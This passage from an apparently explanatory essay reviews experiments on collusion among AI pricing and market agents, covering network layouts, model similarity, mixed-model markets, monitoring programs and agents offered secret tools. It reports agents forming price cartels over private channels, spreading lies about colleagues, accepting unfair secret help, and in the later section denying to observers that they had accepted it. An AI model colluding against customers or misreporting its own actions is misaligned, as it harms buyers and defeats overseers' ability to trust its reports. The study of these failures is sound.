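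One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a significant gain when the researchers increased its runs from 10 to 50, but they had picked it for the extra runs because its first results were high. A new link thus seems to encourage talk that looks like collusion more than it changes what agents do. The design also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

The researchers also varied the public links. When everyone could talk to everyone, teams lost less reward and were less prone to collude over the private channel than under the other layouts. In a separate test, dishonest agents spread false claims that a colleague was unavailable for meetings. The researchers compared a complete network, a star, a chain and three kinds of random network, including the rewired ring of Watts and Strogatz.

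When each dishonest agent lied about a different colleague, belief in the lies often stayed low in the complete network and the star. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to short paths. No two agents in either network are more than two steps apart, so honest agents could check a claim with others nearby. Clustering probably doesn't explain it, because the clustering coefficient is 1 in a complete network and 0 in a star. In most of the networks, when all the dishonest agents repeated the same lie, belief in it rose roughly in line with their number. This resembles Centola and Macy's point that a doubtful story becomes more credible when it comes from several sources.

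Short paths therefore helped the honest agents in these teams, where a few agents were deceiving a majority that wanted accurate information. In the cartel calculation, short paths helped the colluders, because every member of a market-wide cartel wants to hear when another member cheats. An operator would need to know which situation is more likely before treating short paths as a danger.

The results on persuasion are less clear. The researchers told pairs of agents to collude and gave them one of three tactics, such as presenting poor choices as helpful advice. Across three models, the tactics reduced the colluders' average regret in seven of nine cases on the star, but in only three of nine on the complete network and three of nine on a random one. Colluders on the star started with the highest regret, which left more room for improvement, and each average comes from only five runs. These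 results are therefore weak evidence that the star is the most vulnerable layout, especially since the lies had worked poorly there.

An agent's role can matter as much as its links. In a simulated hospital system where everyone shared a channel, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. A few agents had most of the influence, as hubs do in the naming game, but here it came from what they controlled. The researchers recommend monitoring such agents more closely, and found that auditing the private channel and checking claims against reliable records both reduced collusion.

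Neither experiment on AI agents separates the effect of clusters from that of short paths. Researchers could do so with the ring of 1,000 agents, because rerouting the first 1 per cent of its links mainly shortens paths, while raising the share from 25 to 100 per cent mainly reduces clustering. They could place the same pricing agents on versions of the ring with 0, 1, 25 and 100 per cent of links rerouted, let the agents offer secret discounts, and measure how long high prices last. The agents would need to reprice about as often as they exchange messages. Otherwise, news of a discount would reach every agent before the next pricing decision in all four versions.

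## Do similar agents collude more, even without links?

Sellers that want to keep prices high without talking to each other must each guess which price the others have in mind and predict how they will respond if one seller undercuts the rest. Both tasks should be easier for sellers that reason alike, because each can work out what it would do in a rival's place. If agents on the same base model can collude this way, removing the links between them would not stop it.

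### Cooperating with a similar agent

Cooperation is hardest when two sellers meet only once, since neither can punish the other later. Suppose sellers A and B each choose a high or a low price, with these profits:

| | B's price is high | B's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| A's price is high | 3 each | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| A's price is low | A earns 4, B earns 0 | 1 each |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns 1 more by setting a low price, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will price low.

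Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, show that this can change if each agent, before choosing, sees a number that measures how differently the two agents make this decision. The owners set their agents' policies in advance, and a policy can depend on the number. In the simplest version, each owner picks a threshold, and its agent sets a high price only if the number is no greater than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

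If both owners pick a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both agents always set high prices. Now suppose A's owner lowers its threshold to 0.9 to undercut B occasionally. The gap of 0.1 raises the number that both agents see. A's agent now sets a high price 80 per cent of the time, and B's agent does so 90 per cent of the time. A earns 3 if B sets a high price, plus 1 if A sets a low price, so its expected profit is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9, down from 3. A's profit falls because the lower threshold makes the agents less similar, which leads B's agent to set high prices less often.

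Cooperation is possible in this game but not guaranteed. If both thresholds are zero or lower, both agents always set low prices, and neither owner gains by changing its threshold alone. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, in general, a single number can support every cooperative outcome that agents could reach by reading each other's full source code, given a suitable measure of difference.

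Philosophers have long debated whether someone who plays this game against an exact copy should cooperate. The two will choose alike, so they will earn either 3 each or 1 each, which favors cooperating. But neither choice causes the other, and a low price earns 1 more whatever the copy does. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the debate by asking which policies the owners would choose, since the owners are ordinary rivals and need not be alike.

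Agents may not learn to cooperate like this unaided. In a more complex version of the game, full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. Neural networks that only learned to respond to each other averaged −5.26 over 26 runs, so they were defecting. Cooperating with similar agents benefits an agent only if the other already does the same, so it is hard to learn from scratch. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, 26 of 28 pairs then cooperated partially, and the average score was −2.77.

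Similarity can also make agents fail together, as when Anthropic's agents all defected at once in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The theory concerns similarity in how two agents make a particular decision, and a shared base model is only a rough indicator of this because two owners can give the same model different goals.

### Matching prices on a public board

Sellers usually meet more than once, so they can punish each other as well as predict each other. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who covered which niches. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

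Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion. Matching alone does not prove it, since sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete hard. A matched price well above 10 would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic presents the game as an example of what happens when agents act alike. Testing whether similarity caused the outcome requires comparing similar agents with dissimilar ones in the same market, which three other research teams have done.

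### Different goals, data and sizes

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) started with two identical agents and then made them differ in one respect at a time. The agents ran on an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Each agent sold a product that cost 1 to supply. They set new prices every round without exchanging messages. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would have charged 1.92.

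Each agent's instructions set its patience. Patient agents gave the next round's profit a weight of 0.95 relative to the current round's, and impatient agents gave it no weight. Each row of the table averages ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Price | Above the competitive price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22 per cent | 195 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0 per cent | 159 |
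| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10 per cent | 141 |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7 per cent | 151 |
| One large model, one small | 1.78 | 21 per cent | 458 |

The two impatient agents were as similar as the two patient ones but did not collude, so similarity alone was not enough to produce collusion. The pairs with unequal patience and unequal data lost more than half of the price increase, even though they also shared a base model.

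The incentive to cheat explains both results. An impatient agent has no reason to pass up a profitable price cut today. An agent whose rival cannot see its prices has little to fear from cheating. If a rival detects a price cut with probability ρ, collusion requires each agent to weight the next round's profit by at least

δ = (cheating profit − collusive profit) / (cheating profit − collusive profit + ρ × (collusive profit − competitive profit))

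With the profits from the earlier delayed-punishment calculation, the required δ is 0.54 if the rival always notices, 0.70 if it notices half the time, and 1 if it never does.

A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, although prices took more than twice as long to settle. In one run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually began to follow it. Having a leader and a follower may make collusion easier, since only one of them has to set the price. But both models came from the same family, so the test provides little evidence about models from different developers.

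Keppo and colleagues also paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning program, a much simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error how profitable each price is. Prices never settled and ended 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. The Q-learning program kept jumping between prices and did not respond to the other agent's attempts to hold a steady price.

Increasing the number of patient agents had a less clear effect. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five, and conclude that more sellers break up collusion. But all three figures use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, as the baseline. Under the paper's demand formula, the competitive price falls to 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the markups are 46, 23 and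 15 per cent. Five agents never settled on a price, but they still charged well above the competitive one.

Differences between agents also mattered less for GPT-5-mini, a more capable model tested in five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 57 per cent above the competitive price. Unequal patience lowered this markup to 36 per cent, and unequal data lowered it to 42 per cent. Even these mismatched pairs charged more than the identical DeepSeek agents.

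The mismatched pairs may even have colluded better, since they probably earned more while charging less. The two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31 on average, which is above the monopoly price and drives many customers away. By the demand formula, two sellers at that price would earn about 0.24 each per round, barely more than the 0.22 they would earn by competing. At 2.00, the average price with unequal patience, they would each earn 0.33, close to the monopoly profit of 0.34.

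### Four models in eleven markets

The most direct test of diversity is to use models from different developers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used the same demand formula with four sellers. In this setup, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the lowest available level. They could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not identify their rivals' models.

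Lee tested 11 market compositions, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds. Four compositions had a single model, six had two sellers on each of two models, and one had all four models. The main measure was the share of the monopoly gain that sellers captured in the last 50 rounds, where 0 per cent is competitive profit and 100 per cent is the profit of a perfect cartel.

Results varied widely across markets where every agent ran the same model. Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the monopoly gain, Gemini agents 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. GPT agents were not competing, but they captured none of the gain because their prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, so high that they lost customers and earned less than competitive profit.

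Identical agents colluded to different extents depending on the model they ran on, which suggests that likeness was not the main cause of collusion. Sharing a model did help agents coordinate their opening prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Identical agents could therefore start at the same price without exchanging messages, much as the Schelling-point argument predicts. But the shared price was not always a profitable one. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half of competitive profit.

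The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models.

| Models in the market | Share of monopoly gain | Same models, separate markets | Price | Same models, separate markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92 per cent | 76 per cent | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73 per cent | 48 per cent | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35 per cent | 29 per cent | 2.06 | 2.46 |
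| Claude and DeepSeek | 33 per cent | 52 per cent | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Claude and GPT | −4 per cent | 32 per cent | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −11 per cent | 4 per cent | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce the sellers' gain. Sellers captured 31 per cent of the available gain across all mixed markets and 40 per cent across the single-model ones. This difference could easily be due to chance. The results for individual markets are also uncertain. The effect of mixing Gemini and GPT changed direction between the first ten runs and the last ten. After correction for testing seven markets, only the market with all four models showed a statistically significant fall, and only on one of two tests.

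Mixing models looks more useful for customers. The average price was lower in all seven mixed markets than in the corresponding single-model ones, though the difference was tiny for Gemini and Claude. Profit doesn't capture this benefit because a price above the monopoly level hurts both sellers and customers. Prices fell most in markets with GPT agents, whose prices drifted far above the monopoly level in GPT-only markets but not in mixed ones. In the market with all four models, customers kept 94 per cent of the benefit they would lose if a competitive market became a monopoly, compared with 21 per cent in the all-Claude market.

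Lee attributes the pattern to how each model behaved. Gemini and Claude agents changed their prices often in the first 30 rounds and then nearly stopped, so prices in their markets tended to stay at the level they had reached. Gemini agents started with the highest prices, which kept that level high. DeepSeek agents usually cut their prices when a rival undercut them early on, which brought Claude agents' prices down too. GPT agents kept changing their prices throughout. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT agents, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

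High prices in these markets did not depend much on the threat of punishment. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. DeepSeek agents took advantage of this by charging 1.79 on average while their Gemini rivals charged 1.85, and earned more as a result. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable seller could therefore miss the agents that held the price up.

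### Why using different models is an uncertain remedy

Mixing models also failed to prevent collusion in a market where firms choose how much to produce. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which two firms each made two goods, and greater output lowered the price. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it so that each dominates one good. The researchers compared the firms' output with what competing firms would make, and scored the evidence of collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe collusion).

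Average scores ranged from 2.80 to 3.20 for pairs using the same model and from 2.93 to 3.60 for mixed pairs. The highest score came from GPT-5 Mini paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although each model scored below 3 when paired with itself. Unequal costs may explain why similarity did not matter. If each firm can make a different good more cheaply, both can see how to divide the market without reasoning alike.

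The three studies are compatible if only some differences between agents disrupt collusion. Keppo and colleagues' impatient agent had a reason to undercut its rival, and their agent without price data could not tell when to retaliate. The Q-learning program could not follow a steady price. A different base model might have any of these effects or none. A smaller model followed its larger rival, and Gemini agents raised the price for everyone.

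A rule requiring competitors to use different models could therefore raise prices. Suppose four sellers all used Lee's DeepSeek model, and a regulator made two of them switch to Lee's Gemini model. Going by Lee's averages, the price would rise from 1.51 to 1.82, and the sellers' share of the monopoly gain would rise from 24 to 73 per cent. Switching to four different models would instead have lowered the price to 1.41. The regulator would have to test the particular combination, and test it again whenever a developer updated a model. Lee expects the ranking of models to change quickly.

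Models from different developers may also be more alike than they seem, since they often make the same mistakes. Two agents on the same model can still differ in the ways that mattered most in Keppo and colleagues' work, and their owners control these differences through instructions and access to data. A company could change the instructions or data access to avoid collusion without replacing the model, but that might reduce its profit.

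In German markets with two petrol stations, margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software. As Lee points out, this compares having an algorithm with not having one. The finding is sometimes taken to support diversity, although it does not compare two stations on the same algorithm with two on different ones.

The evidence on whether telling agents not to collude works is contradictory, even for one model. When Keppo and colleagues instructed two patient GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, close to cost. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, a written ban raised the average score of GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60, though across all pairs the ban made almost no difference. Obeying may be easier in a pricing game, where cutting the price is an obvious way to compete.

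Penalties worked better than the ban. The researchers added a program that monitored output and market shares, issued warnings, and imposed fines starting at 35 per cent of a round's profit. Severe collusion fell from 50 to 6 per cent of runs, and the average score fell for every pair, whether or not the two firms shared a model. However, the program punished some of the patterns the score measures, so firms could lower their score by avoiding those patterns without otherwise competing harder.

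Another option is to control the behaviour of a few important agents. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found that language models choosing quantities raised prices to as much as 200 per cent above the competitive level. Collusion broke down when a few dominant agents had to choose the most profitable quantity given their rivals' current choices. This remedy makes some agents behave differently in a way chosen to disrupt collusion, whereas switching to another developer's model may or may not disrupt it.

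### One agent that refuses

Explicit collusion needs a willing partner, so one model that refuses can sometimes prevent it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret help in two competitive games, through either a private channel to one partner or strategic hints that only the pair would see. The offer stated that using it would be unfair to the other players, and the help became available only if the chosen partner also agreed.

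Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the offers. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused them all. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 always accepted but usually chose Claude as their partner, so most of their alliances never began:

| Model that accepted the offer | Private channels that opened | Shared hints that began |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 per cent | 3 per cent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 per cent | 5 per cent |
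| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 per cent | 97 per cent |

Gemini was rarely refused because it tended to choose other partners. In 99 per cent of the hint offers it accepted, it picked GPT-4.1. A refusing agent therefore protects against collusion mainly when would-be colluders approach it. Each agent in the experiment could also invite only one partner per offer, whereas in a real market an agent that was refused could try another.

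Refusal also depended heavily on wording. When the offer did not call the channel unfair or mention working against others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58 per cent of the time. Four newer models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, also accepted every neutral offer when the prompt did not mention an outside evaluator. When the prompt did mention one, Claude Sonnet 5 refused every time, even if the evaluator could not see its decision. Someone trying to start a cartel has no reason to call it unfair or mention an evaluator.

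Asking agents afterwards is not a reliable check. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool. When the observer could see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, the two GPT models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Denials were very rare when the observer could check the record, so an operator needs its own log of which channels agents open.

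Tacit collusion involves no invitation that an agent could refuse. An agent can still disrupt it by competing, but Lee's results suggest that the agent has to keep competing after the market settles. Claude agents cut their prices early and then mostly stopped responding to rivals.

### What a map of messages leaves out

Suppose the forty companies publish their agents' prices, and regulators block all messages between the agents. A map of message links would show forty unconnected dots, yet every agent could see a rival's price cut as soon as it appeared, as if it were directly linked to every other agent. If access to the price list counted as a link, the map would be a star with the list at the center, but it would look the same whether or not the agents were colluding.

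An investigator therefore needs records of prices as well as messages. The timing of price changes can show which agents lead, which follow and how quickly others respond to a cut. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a monitoring program that detected suspicious patterns in market data without reading any messages. These patterns can mislead, because a rise in the wholesale price would also make all forty agents raise their prices at about the same time. It would help to know each agent's base model, instructions and data sources, because similarities in these can make agents respond alike without any contact.

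Hiding prices from rivals could make tacit collusion harder, as it did in Keppo and colleagues' study when one agent lost access to the other's past prices. But customers often need public prices to find the cheapest seller, so hiding them from everyone could weaken competition. A narrower rule could restrict pricing agents' access to rivals' price data while leaving prices visible to buyers, but it would be hard to enforce if an agent can browse the same web page as a customer.

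Message links matter more when agents hold information that their rivals cannot see. In one of Zeng and Rudzicz's games, players hid their cards and could challenge each other's bluffs. Pairs with a private channel revealed their hands in about 80 per cent of messages and often promised not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. A map of messages would be most useful where bids or discounts are secret, and least useful where agents can learn everything they need from a public price list.
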